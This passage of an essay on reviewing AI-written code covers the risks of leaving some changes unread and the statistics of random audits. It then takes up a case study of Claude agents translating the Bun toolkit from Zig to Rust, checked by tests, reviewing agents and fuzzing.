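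However, no one reads the changes in the other pile before they are merged, and some faulty changes look harmless. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken how almost everyone viewed their mail. His team realised this only after merging it. Automatic checks like those in Meta's RADAR system can also miss faults that depend on how people use the product.

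Reviewers used to judge risk partly by who wrote the code, but this no longer works as well. One engineer said she used to review colleagues' code less rigorously when she knew it usually worked. Now she feels she has to examine every change as if an intern had written it, because she can't tell how closely her colleagues checked the agent's output.

A sorting rule can also change how people behave. If a team exempts changes under 50 lines from human review, authors in a hurry will submit many changes just under that limit. Newman and colleagues also caution that tools which direct reviewers to particular places may make them less able to find defects on their own.

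### Random audits

A random audit can test whether the unread changes are as safe as the sorting rule assumes. The team picks some of them by chance, and people examine those carefully. If a share q of the changes is defective, a sample of n contains at least one defective change with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Each sampled change has probability 1 − q of being sound, so all n are sound with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The formula assumes the sample is small compared with the total.

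| Changes sampled | If 5% are defective | If 1% are defective | If 0.1% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A clean audit puts an upper bound on the share of defective changes, but it doesn't show that the share is zero. If a team samples 300 changes and finds no defects, the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent, the value of q that solves (1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. If the true share were any higher, a sample of this size would include a defective change more than 95 percent of the time. For a clean sample of n changes, the bound is roughly 3/n. If the team merged 10,000 changes, a defective share of 1 percent would mean about 100 defective changes.

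All of this assumes that auditors recognise a defect when they see one. If they spot a defective change with probability p, the chance that they report at least one is 1 − (1 − q·p)ⁿ, so the 1 percent bound applies to q·p instead of q. If they notice half of the defective changes, the bound on q rises to about 2 percent, or 200 changes in 10,000. If they notice only 21 percent, the rate at which people found the unchecked quantity in Braz and colleagues' experiment, it rises to 4.7 percent, or about 470. A careless audit therefore makes the code look safer than it is, because the auditors report fewer defects. A team can estimate p by planting faults, as in the test for rubber-stamping.

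A random sample also gives little information about rare kinds of change. If 200 of the 10,000 changes affect permissions, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Finding no defects in those six gives an upper bound of 39 percent on the defect rate for permissions changes, which is practically no reassurance about the changes that could do the most damage. The team should sample the permissions changes separately or read all 200.

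Audits take fairly little reviewer time. At 12 minutes per change, reviewing 300 changes takes 60 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 2,000. But audits mostly measure defects and remove few of them. If 100 of the 10,000 changes are defective, the sample will contain three on average, and the other 97 will remain in the product. An audit is useful only if the team acts on what it finds, for example by sending more changes like the defective ones to human reviewers.

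### A million new lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with too much code to read in full. Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and its command-line program gets over 22 million downloads a month. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude agents translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days from start to merge. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a then-unreleased Anthropic model, so the company benefits from the story.

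At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines once takes about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. The change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours. If Sumner had read for 12 hours a day, he could have read about 5 percent of those lines before the merge.

Bun's test suite was the main substitute for reading the code. Because the suite was written in TypeScript, the agents could run the same tests on the new program as on the old one. On one platform, it had about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation only after every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

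Two further agents reviewed each piece of code before it was committed. They saw the changes but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the program would free the same memory twice. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. When he saw a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

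For most of the 11 days, he also monitored the agents' output for problems, and he read over the guide they followed. On Bun's website, he adds that he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He says he also read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, which StrongDM's rule would have forbidden.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. They also began feeding automatically generated inputs to the parts of Bun that interpret files, a technique called fuzzing. By July the fuzzing had run about 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes, which people reviewed.

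By Sumner's count in July, the translation had introduced 19 known regressions (things that had stopped working), and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the code that registered a file was inside a check. Zig always runs such code, but the Rust version skips it in the builds that users get, so a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes failed. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed the difference.

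Another regression should have been easier to spot. Bun could store 8.4 million long filenames until an agent used a temporary number in the translation, which cut the limit to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that. A comment in the code marked the number as a stand-in until a later phase, and anyone who read it would probably have asked about it.

Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a low number, but it includes only those that somebody had noticed within two months of the merge. The translation also fixed many old faults. In a memory test by the hosting company Prisma, the old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds. By July the new version was in wide use because Anthropic had built it into its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) confirmed its inclusion by inspecting the program.

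*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first full release of Bun in Rust on 20 August. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 list fixes for two more regressions and several other faults. At least one of the regressions first appeared in version 1.4.1, so it came from work done after the first Rust release. As more changes build on the translated code, it will get harder to tell which faults came from the translation.

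Few projects could copy this approach without a lot of preparation. Bun's developers had spent years writing tests that didn't depend on the programming language, and they could settle almost any question about how the new program should behave by checking the old one. An engineer who asks an agent for a new feature has no old version to compare it with, so someone still has to decide what the feature should do and check that it does.
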